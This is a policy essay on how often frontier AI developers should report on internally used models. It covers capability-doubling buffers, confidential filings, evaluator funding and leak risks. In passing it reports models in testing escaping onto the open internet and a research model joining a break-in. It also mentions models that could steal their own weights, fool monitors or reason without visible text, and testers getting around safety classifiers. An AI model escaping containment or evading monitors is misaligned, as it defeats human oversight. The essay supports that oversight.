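The two kinds of duty give a company different reasons to stop testing. Suppose the faults found on the first day of testing are worth 8 units to the company, and those found on each further day are worth half as much as the previous day's. Under a blocking duty, the company also loses a day's use of the model for each day it tests. If a day's use is worth 1.5 units, the company tests for three days, because a fourth would be worth only 1 unit. If a day's use is worth 5 units, it tests for one day.

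The more useful a model is, therefore, the less time a self-interested company would spend testing it, even though the most useful models are often the most dangerous. A rule could counter this by setting minimum tests, and a sensible company might test a more powerful model for longer because it would expect to find more serious faults. Under a clock-starting duty, the company can use the model while it tests, so an extra day of testing takes up only the testers' time. If a day of their time is worth 0.3 units, the company tests for five days in either case, but any faults can do damage during those five days.

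Safety work should hold up training or internal use only when its results could change the decision to proceed, or when it is a precaution that would be useless afterward. A company should find out whether a model will try to steal its own weights before giving it access to them. It can finish a chapter on the model's honesty a month later, and the chapter will be better because the company can draw on real use.

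A rule could require a brief notice before internal use and a full report some weeks later. If Anthropic had been given 30 days for the full report on Mythos Preview, it would have had twelve fewer days to write than it actually took, but it could have included a month of incidents that it didn't know about when internal use began. To limit the rush at the end, the rule could let a company file on time with unfinished sections marked and complete them later.

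The notice would not have to create much work. Anthropic's reviewers had already written a recommendation for the company's leaders, and a law could have required the company to send a copy to a regulator before lifting the block. Sending it unedited would take minutes. But the company's lawyers would probably want to read it first, and reviewers who knew that outsiders would see their recommendation might write more cautiously.

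## Whether evidence from one model covers the next

Rules that require quarterly reports, or a full report some weeks after internal use begins, may let a company use a model for weeks before it files a full report. In the meantime, outsiders have to rely on the previous report. These rules assume that the company's findings about the last model it assessed are enough for outsiders to judge the one its staff are using now.

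Greenblatt accepts this assumption as long as progress is fairly slow and continuous and the safeguards include a buffer. He suggests making the buffer large enough to cover any model the company has a reasonable chance of training within the next several months, ideally the next six. He thinks companies could no longer maintain this buffer if progress sped up greatly.

Greenblatt's example is an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic had to meet a level's security standard only after determining that a model had reached that level, which it did while preparing a release. A thief could have stolen the weights much earlier. If the safeguards were not ready even then, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Greenblatt thought this arrangement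 was fine as long as the last model's security was already good enough for the next model.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for the coming months and years, alongside its Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps both. One early goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security, which Anthropic had done by 2 April. But launching a project does not put a safeguard in place, and GovAI points out that Anthropic describes the goals as "no hard commitments". Anthropic has planned for stronger models, but it has not promised that the safeguards will be ready first.

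### How far ahead the model in use can be

Suppose capability doubles every *D* days. Let *L* be the lag, in days, from the date a report describes until the next report replaces it. By then, the strongest model in use may be 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the strongest one in the report.

Under a quarterly rule, if staff first use a model just after one quarter's cutoff, the next cutoff is 91 days away. If the company then has 30 days to file, *L* is 121.

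| Capability doubles every | Doublings in 121 days | Model in use, compared with the last one reported |
|---|---|---|
| 212 days (seven months) | 0.57 | 1.5 times as capable |
| 122 days (four months) | 0.99 | 2.0 times |
| 89 days (three months) | 1.36 | 2.6 times |

With a doubling time of 122 days, a buffer of six months of progress is one and a half doublings, so the safeguards have to work for a model about 2.8 times as capable as the last one assessed. That is more than the 2.0 in the table. The buffer becomes too small if the doubling time falls below about 81 days, because more than one and a half doublings then fit into 121 days.

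The company built its buffer to last 183 days, and the buffer has to last 121. It runs out too soon if progress is more than about 1.5 times as fast as the company assumed (183 divided by 121), whatever doubling time the company started from.

A longer reporting interval can also use up the buffer. If Anthropic took the full six months its policy allows between Risk Reports, and another 30 days to publish, as it did in August 2026, the lag would be 213 days. A six-month buffer would then run out a month early, even if progress matched the forecast exactly. Anthropic's system cards would fill part of the gap, but mainly for models it releases.

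### What the doubling times measure

The usual figures for *D* come from METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

Task length is a rough measure of capability and does not measure risk. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and chooses ones that a computer can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that AI agents do worse on messier work and that time horizons vary greatly between fields. A model whose time horizon has doubled may therefore be no better at designing a pathogen. The harm it could do also depends on what it can access and who monitors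 it.

One doubling can also be a bigger step than another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The "2.0 times" in the table could therefore be a modest step for one generation of models and a large one for another.

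The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of 10% in a doubling time of 122 days changes the 2.0 in the table to between 1.9 and 2.1. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that the analysis could not test and that could change the doubling time.

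A bigger difficulty is that the tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the strongest models reliably. METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When it enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured how long humans take on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update published on 20 November, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A regulator would therefore have the most reliable estimates of the doubling time for models that companies have already replaced.

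### Whether progress has sped up

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

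METR read the private version as part of an 11-week investigation inside the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in a share-offering document that it had met its threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but someone relying on the August report would have had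 a misleading picture of the company's position 118 days after the date the report described, which is almost exactly the lag under a quarterly rule.

The main findings of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rely partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though with much uncertainty.

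A six-month buffer under a quarterly rule fails at a speedup of about 1.5 times. If Anthropic had sized its safeguards for the earlier pace, it would be well past that limit by METR's central estimate and roughly at it by the bottom of the confidence interval. thezvi adds that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which the buffer would have survived. The quarterly reports Greenblatt preferred may therefore have been too infrequent for the faster progress that happened.

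Applying the speedup to task lengths gives a more alarming result. If horizons had been doubling every 89 days and now grew 1.9 times as fast, they would double every 47 days, and the model in use could have a horizon about six times as long as that of the last one reported. Nobody has measured this, and the calculation assumes that each point on the index always adds the same proportion to task length, which Fithian's results give some reason to doubt.

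The estimate of 1.9 is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4, just within what the buffer covers. One possible explanation METR gives for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Overall, METR thinks the true figure could be near 1.3 or near 3.

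Outsiders can't settle the matter from the published evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

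The released models show a much steadier trend. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. A regulator therefore needs to know about internal models before it can decide how often companies should report on them.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The August Risk Report could cover only the first of these. In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People are poor judges of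 their own productivity, but the change suggests that a report on Mythos 5 would have been an unreliable guide to how Anthropic was working by the autumn.

### Evidence that real work is changing more slowly

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks that benchmarks exaggerate how fast AI agents are improving. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares METR's trend with data on the work that agents do inside OpenAI and Google. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. Real work is messy, and benchmark designers favour tasks with a clear right answer.

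OpenAI's own figures partly support him. Its *Research acceleration* reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That performance falls well short of METR's time horizons of many hours.

But even these figures show fairly fast growth. The agents succeeded on 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and on 35% of tasks twice as long in October. Unless the mix of tasks changed, the length of task they could handle at that level of reliability more than doubled in about seven months. With a seven-month doubling time, the model in use would be about 1.5 times ahead of the last one reported, so a six-month buffer sized for four-month doublings would easily cover that gap. If Naam is right about real work, the case for a quarterly rule is much stronger than METR's findings suggest.

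His argument applies best to risks that depend on long, messy projects, such as automating research. It is less reassuring about hacking, where a model can often check for itself whether an attack has worked.

### Jumps that an average hides

Greenblatt's other condition was continuity, and a model can meet it on average while failing it in the area that matters most. For example, between two reports a model could become 8 times as capable in cybersecurity and 1.26 times as capable in each of coding, research and biology. If the four areas have equal weight, the geometric mean, which is the right average for multiples, is 2.0. A buffer of 2.8 covers that average, but the safeguards against hacking now have to handle three doublings in cybersecurity capability, which is a year of progress at a doubling time of 122 days.

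Real capabilities are similarly uneven. On tasks of around two hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of their work monitoring training runs but only 25% of their work writing code to run models for users.

Models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down has recently jumped. Developers monitor models partly by reading that text, so a model that needs it less is harder to supervise. Using data up to April 2026, researchers forecast that models could exceed a time horizon of 7 minutes without written reasoning by 2028, and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which began rolling out in September, at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The estimate is loose because Astra came close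 to the top of the available tests, but even 15 minutes is about two years ahead of the forecast.

A safety report written in the spring could have relied on written reasoning in good faith, but by the autumn that part of its argument would have needed review, even if the model's general scores had risen as expected. A buffer therefore has to be set separately for each dangerous ability, and for abilities that weaken the safeguards.

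### When to shorten the interval

A regulator could base the reporting interval on how quickly progress uses up the buffer. If progress is *k* times as fast as the company assumed when it designed its safeguards, a six-month buffer lasts 183/*k* days. The time between reports plus the time allowed for filing has to fit within that period.

| Speed compared with the pace assumed | How long the buffer lasts | A schedule that fits |
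|---|---|---|
| The same | 183 days | Quarterly, with 30 days to file |
| 1.4 times (METR's estimate across all developers) | 131 days | Quarterly, with 30 days to file |
| 1.9 times (METR's estimate for Anthropic) | 96 days | Every two months, with 30 days to file |
| 2.8 times (the top of METR's interval for Anthropic) | 65 days | Monthly, with 30 days to file |

The company could strengthen its safeguards instead, but this quickly becomes difficult. If progress sped up by a factor of 1.9, so that capability doubled about every 64 days instead of every 122, six months of progress would produce a model about 7 times as capable, rather than 2.8 times. The company would have to defend against a system quite unlike any it had tested, which is probably why Greenblatt doubted that a buffer could survive much faster progress.

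Evidence for shortening the interval should come from results rather than the size of training runs, which can mislead. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, similarly reports that capabilities across the industry improved in 2025 largely without bigger training runs. It explains why the International AI Safety Report, a review backed by 30 countries, had begun to publish updates between its yearly editions.

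A regulator also can't wait for certainty. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published a week later, so measuring the pace carefully took nearly as long as the quarterly reporting interval it might have changed. It would be better to set the rule in advance, for example by requiring reports every two months once a credible estimate exceeds 1.5. The company could return to quarterly reports if later estimates fell back. Switching unnecessarily would mean some extra paperwork for the company, but failing to switch when needed could leave its safeguards lagging behind its models for months.

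### When to ask for notice in advance

More frequent reports help only partly, because developers have 30 days to file. Even monthly reports leave a lag of about 61 days. If progress runs at more than three times the assumed pace, a buffer sized for six months of progress won't cover that lag, and the regulator would have to cut the filing time sharply or require notice before internal use.

A sudden jump in a model's abilities calls for earlier notice, because no fixed interval deals with it reliably. Developers can often predict a jump, or at least recognise it when it happens. thezvi lists a forecast of a future model's metrics among the data that Anthropic showed METR. A rule could require a company to record such forecasts for each dangerous ability before training. If an early checkpoint scored above the level its safeguards were built for, the company would have to notify the regulator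 before staff used the model for work. Companies might forecast high scores to avoid giving notice, but then they would have to explain why their safeguards were adequate for the model they had predicted.

Advance notice also makes sense when a model reaches the top score on tests for a dangerous ability. Another high score on the same tests would add little information, so the company can no longer show how far the next model is from the edge of the buffer. The other clear case is when a safeguard fails against a model already in use. OpenAI's staff knew by 26 May that models in testing had reached the open internet, so the company had no buffer for containment from that date. With 30 days to file after the end of June, a quarterly report covering that date could have arrived after the Hugging Face intrusion.

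## Whether confidential filing and outside inspection answer the objections

Regulators can collect early or frequent reports without publishing them. Most of the harms developers fear from disclosure would happen only if rivals, thieves, investors or journalists read the reports, so developers might object much less if only a few officials saw them. But with fewer readers, an error or a lie is more likely to go unnoticed, so someone may have to inspect the company to check whether its filing is true.

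### Which objections depend on the reader

| Company's objection | If only a regulator reads the report |
|---|---|
| Rivals learn launch dates and research methods | Largely disappears, unless the filing leaks |
| News of progress makes rivals speed up | Largely disappears, but rivals also don't hear when a developer slows down |
| Attackers learn how the defences work | Shrinks, though the government now holds a copy they could steal |
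| Investors react to forecasts | Largely disappears, though officials could trade on what they read |
| Admitting problems attracts criticism | Shrinks, because the public can't object but the regulator can |
| Reports take time to prepare | Remains |
| A deadline before internal use makes staff rush | Remains |
| Nobody can say exactly when the duty applies | Remains |

Greenblatt gives three reasons for opposing a deadline before internal use. Confidential filing helps with only one of them, companies' resistance to unilateral disclosure. It therefore makes a quarterly report on internal models much easier to accept, but does little to answer the objections to a rule that stops work until the company has filed.

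Charnock and colleagues did not estimate how much work their proposed reports would take. They expect most of it to come at the start, when a developer has to list its internal models and decide who reports on them. After that, the developer could reuse material from its system cards and safety cases.

### What to publish and what to send in confidence

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish a general report and send the sensitive details to regulators or independent evaluators. The table gives one item from each of their four categories of information, with the risk of disclosing it and their remedy.

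| Category | Example | Risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Share of the company's internal computing for running models that goes to internally deployed ones | Reveals research strategy and may make rivals race | Publish a rough or normalised figure; give the exact one to regulators, or to third parties who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Usage | How long models work without human steering | Attracts public criticism; details could reveal how the company works | Publish a general summary; give details to trusted third parties |
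| Safety mitigations | How the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors | Shows attackers where the weaknesses are | Publish a redacted account; send full documents through secure channels |
| Governance | Who has access to internal models | Exposes weak internal controls | Publish a summary; let outsiders review the details in confidence |

Safety mitigations include training that shapes a model's behaviour and safeguards that catch violations. An attacker gains little from learning that a company trains its model on a set of written principles, but could gain a lot from a description of the safeguards. Sharing such details privately has already been useful. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that detect forbidden requests. The testers found several ways around the classifiers, and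 the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

Confidentiality may also help with a problem specific to governance. If companies publish their internal rules, a company with mediocre rules can point to a rival's worse rules and claim that its own are good enough. It can't make that comparison if it never sees the rival's filing.

Charnock and colleagues also warn that a company that must disclose what it finds may look less carefully. Confidential filing weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it, because the regulator still sees the findings and could act on them.

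If companies won't disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items:

1. Which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them.
2. How the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones.
3. Which safety mitigations it applies to internal models.
4. What proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.

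None of these requires the company to reveal how it divides its computing power. Charnock and colleagues defend the first three partly on the grounds that companies already disclose similar information or may soon have to. Disclosing them would therefore add little burden, but a regulator might also learn little new. The fourth item would probably be the most informative, because an error or deliberate sabotage in a training pipeline could carry over into the next model. They think this item may belong in a private report, since a low figure would expose a gap in oversight.

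### Quarterly filings on automated research

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require some AI developers to file confidential reports. The requirement would cover developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would report every quarter on how far they had automated their AI research, and again within four business days of discovering a material change.

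The group singles out automated research for three reasons. It could speed up progress in every dangerous field until safety standards fell behind. People are likely to oversee the research less closely as AI does more of it, so the reporting has to start early. And nobody outside the companies can determine whether automation leads to runaway progress or stalls, because the evidence comes from internal deployments.

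The filings would rely on figures an inspector could check, mainly the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work in each category of research. A company's own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work its models replaced, would only supplement them. The regulator would also need the totals, because the share can stay the same while the amount of autonomous research grows. If a developer goes from using 20 of its 100 units of computing power for autonomous research to using 40 of 200, the amount doubles but the share is still 20%.

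Companies would also report what proportion of their models' autonomous output people had examined. Suppose a model has made 20 harmful changes among many thousands of harmless ones. If reviewers examine a random 5% of all the changes, the chance that they see at least one of the harmful ones is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the model's output grows tenfold and the company hires no more reviewers, they examine only 0.5%, and the chance of seeing at least one of 20 harmful changes falls to about 10%. Reviewers may also see a harmful change without recognising it, so the blueprint would also test whether they have enough time and information to judge the work, and whether they can step in before the company uses it.

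The four-day filing would greatly shorten the delay that a quarterly rule allows, but only for changes in research automation. If a model suddenly became much better at hacking while the company's research methods stayed the same, this part of the blueprint would not require the company to report anything until the next quarterly report, which might not mention hacking. The blueprint leaves such risks to each company's published safety framework, incident reports and government examiners.

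Americans for Responsible Innovation adapted the scheme from US securities law, under which listed companies file quarterly reports and announce certain important events within four business days. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, similarly argue that standardised AI disclosures can build trust, as financial disclosure standards did for securities markets. But investors, journalists and rival firms can all check a listed company's filings for mistakes. Under the blueprint, filings stay confidential apart from public summaries of safety, evaluation and oversight, so the government would have to do most of this checking.

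In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the group's framework as a way to give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. The timing was good for the group because Clayton's task force was then deciding what to recommend on the government's relationship with developers.

### Voluntary and public, or compulsory and secret

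The Institute for Progress, a think tank, generally prefers publication to confidential filing. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies publish a great deal about automated research, including the tasks they delegate to AI, how often people intervene, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Companies would share some especially sensitive information only with the government.

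Fist and colleagues think companies exaggerate the commercial danger. Most frontier developers in the United States and China probably already know the general technical findings, so publishing them would change little. Information about one company's research is more sensitive, but they think the public interest in it is greater. They also point out that companies used to be more open. OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3's design and training in 2020, and Google published detailed research in 2022 on how computing power and data affect a model's abilities.

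Yet they do not want a law to require these disclosures. They would require companies to publish only risk management information, including safety frameworks and the documents that set out how a model should behave, and would also require incident reports. For other disclosures, they rely on employees to press their managers and on industry bodies to set a norm. That seems optimistic, since a company that publishes alone gives its rivals information and gets none back. The plan also seems to conflict with one of their own tests for a good policy, that it shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies.

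The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, falls between the two approaches. According to Fist and colleagues, it would require a public framework covering decisions to deploy models internally, periodic confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. In effect, it would make much of what California's SB 53 requires federal law.

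### Checking the reports from inside

A confidential report is useful only if it is true. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider could check, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because the company's published framework is a record that could later embarrass it. That may deter a company from publishing something false, but it is less reassuring about a confidential summary, because the people best able to contradict the summary may never read it.

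In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Charnock and colleagues call the result the first cross-company assessment of the risks from internal deployment. An assessor who works with several companies can ask them all the same questions, which makes the answers easier to compare than reports each company writes in its own way.

The coverage of METR's report depended on which companies took part, and xAI was not among the four that did. An assessor with access to a model can test what it can do but, unless the assessor can also search the company's records, has to trust the company that no better model exists. The findings also go out of date. METR's report covered February and March and came out on 19 May. By 26 May, a team at OpenAI knew that models in testing had reached the open internet.

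Testing models and examining companies catch different failures. As Americans for Responsible Innovation explains, a test can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold and that the company has not responded, while an examination can show that the company never ran the test. The blueprint therefore calls for both, with a standing team of examiners like the one the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks. A whistleblower's report could prompt an extra examination.

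Evaluators who work inside a company for months could see more than a visiting assessor. On 12 September 2026 Amodei and Altman committed Anthropic and OpenAI to independent evaluators. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed this the same day but urged the federal government to make the voluntary commitments enforceable. It is unclear whether anyone has started work under them. METR's staff had arrived at Anthropic a month before the commitments were made, and OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its assessors in October.

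The voluntary White House accord also provides for an external auditor. The value of this provision depends mostly on how much access companies give the auditor and whether anyone outside reads the results.

Anthropic has since proposed making outside evaluation compulsory. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary of the company's draft, describes evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department, regularly review each developer and its models, and report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. If evaluators had to report only risks on that scale, one who learned in May that OpenAI's models had escaped onto the internet might not have had to report it. A lower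 reporting threshold would let officials hear about such warning signs without giving them more power to block a model.

### Who pays the evaluators

Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that under Anthropic's draft, AI companies could pay the salaries of the people who evaluate them. Evaluators who depend on a company's money have a reason to avoid findings that might lose them the contract. Working unpaid would not entirely remove the problem, because evaluators would still need access, and the company could end a voluntary arrangement.

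Under Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint, government examiners would do all the work at first. Private evaluators would join only in fields where the regulator had certified that there were enough qualified ones. Companies would pay into a fund run by the regulator instead of paying their evaluators directly. Later, each company would choose one evaluator for each field of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. Evaluators would also rotate between companies, and the law would restrict them in taking jobs at the companies they examine.

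The blueprint would also cap the share of an evaluator's revenue that comes from any one developer. The small number of developers limits how strict the cap can be. If the law covers only five, an evaluator that works for no one else will get at least 20% of its revenue from one of them. A lower cap would favour large auditing firms that have clients in other industries and are less likely to specialise in frontier AI.

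Rotation also has a drawback, because an evaluator who leaves just after learning how a company works takes much of that knowledge with them. Longer stays allow deeper work but give evaluators more time to start thinking like the company's staff. A team could replace only some of its members each year.

### Leaks and the limits of a small agency

Confidential filings under the blueprint would be exempt from freedom of information requests. Rivals couldn't use such requests to obtain the reports, but a spy could still steal them or an official could pass them on. Suppose five developers each file four reports a year, and each report independently has a 1% chance of leaking. The chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. In practice the risks aren't independent, since one break-in at the agency could expose all 20 reports.

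The damage from a leak depends on what the filings contain. Leaking the proportion of changes that people review would embarrass a developer but would hardly help a rival build a better model. Leaking a description of a working safeguard would be more dangerous, and officials may not need a copy if they can read it at the company. A regulator could reasonably collect simple figures from every developer and leave the most sensitive documents at the company.

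Inspection needs far more staff than reading reports does. If each of the five developers also files two material-change reports a year, the agency receives 30 reports. Reading them at 15 working days each takes 450 working days a year, which is about two full-time officials' work. Keeping four inspectors at each company would take 20 inspectors. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main centre for testing AI models, at least $84 million a year. The Institute for Progress had earlier proposed a staff of 184, so 20 inspectors would be about a ninth of that staff. That looks manageable, but it would be a serious commitment for an agency that also has to test models and advise the rest of the government.

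They also want CAISI to place its own staff inside companies and to support the companies' security and alignment work through contracts, for example by subsidising computing power. An agency that funds a company's safety programme might be slow to report that the programme is failing, so separate teams should probably do the funding and the inspecting.

### Political use of the filings

A confidential report protects a company from its rivals but gives officials information they could use against it. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

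On 27 August a federal court ruled that the Defense Department had acted unlawfully in labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The court found that the label was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's insistence on limits to military and surveillance uses of its models (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The dispute was over a public position and involved no confidential filing. But an official who wanted to punish a company could use its candid report about security problems as a pretext, and the company might then need months in court to prove the real motive.

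Several proposals would limit what officials can do. Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. Under the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The blueprint would also bar penalties based solely on a truthful disclosure.

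These limits apply to formal orders and penalties, and might not stop an official from quietly using a filing to deny a company a contract. A law could let only named safety staff open the filings, require a record of each access, and bar other departments from using the contents. A bar without exceptions would be hard to justify, because a defence department has a legitimate interest in whether the models it buys are secure.

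### Giving rivals the model itself

A more radical proposal would end secrecy towards rivals, the companies that developers worry about most. Once a developer used a model internally, it would also have to let researchers at rival developers use it. Those researchers would send the model requests, as customers do, but would not receive its weights.

The aim is to weaken the incentive to race. A company with the best model for AI research can use it to build better models in every other field, so its rivals feel they have to automate their research too. If all these companies could use the same model, building it would give less of an advantage.

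Suppose a model for automating research costs 6 units to build. It is worth 10 to its developer if only the developer's staff can use it, but 4 if rivals can use it too. The developer gains 4 if it has exclusive use, so it builds the model. If it has to share, it would lose 2, so it would rather wait for someone else to build one. But if customers would also pay 5 for access, the developer gains 3 even when it has to share, so it still builds the model.

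The proposal's author concedes this last point, since coding models already earn AI companies a great deal of money. The author also expects the rule to speed up progress in the short term by making weaker companies competitive again, and thinks the US government currently lacks the technical capacity to check that companies comply. A developer might give its rivals a weakened version or charge them an absurd price. If the rule applied only in the United States, Chinese developers could keep automating research without sharing anything.

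Rivals' safety teams could test models that the public never sees, possibly including ones like the research model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in. This is attractive, but the rule would also give many more people access to a new model before anyone had finished assessing it. Rivals could also train their own models on its answers. Fist and colleagues want the government to help companies stop foreign competitors from doing this, so a law that enabled domestic competitors to do it would meet fierce opposition.

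A regulator could pursue part of the same aim while making far less information public. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, cites game theory research from MIT and Columbia and describes trust and transparency as the two ingredients of a successful slowdown among rival AI companies. A regulator that received everyone's filings could announce each quarter that no developer had passed an agreed level of automation, without revealing how close any of them was. This would calm a race based on false fears, but the first quarter in which the regulator could not make the announcement would intensify it.

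### What the public can no longer see

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the Trump administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it. In a coalition letter on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to release it. The group also wants most company filings to stay secret. These positions are compatible, because a government can publish its rules while keeping companies' answers confidential. If the rules are also secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials asked sensible questions or treated companies equally.

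The blueprint offers the public some substitutes, including published safety frameworks and a yearly government report that combines the companies' figures. With so few companies, the combined figures may conceal the most important fact, which is that one company is far ahead. Suppose autonomous work takes up 20% of the computing power used for research at four companies and 70% at a fifth. The public would see only the 30% average, while a company at 20% could work out that the other four average 32.5%. Publishing the highest figure without naming the company would tell the public more, though rivals might guess whose it was.

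An outside assessor can also tell the public something about a report the public can't read, as METR did with Anthropic's private Risk Report. The assessor needs the right to publish a conclusion the company dislikes, even if the evidence stays secret and outsiders can't check it.

Confidentiality could also expire after a year or two, when launch dates and quarterly computing figures have lost most of their commercial value, and a law could then require their publication. Publication would come too late for anyone to act on the risks in the report, but employees, evaluators and journalists could compare what a company had told the regulator with what they knew. A company deciding whether to leave a model out of its filing would have to expect that comparison.
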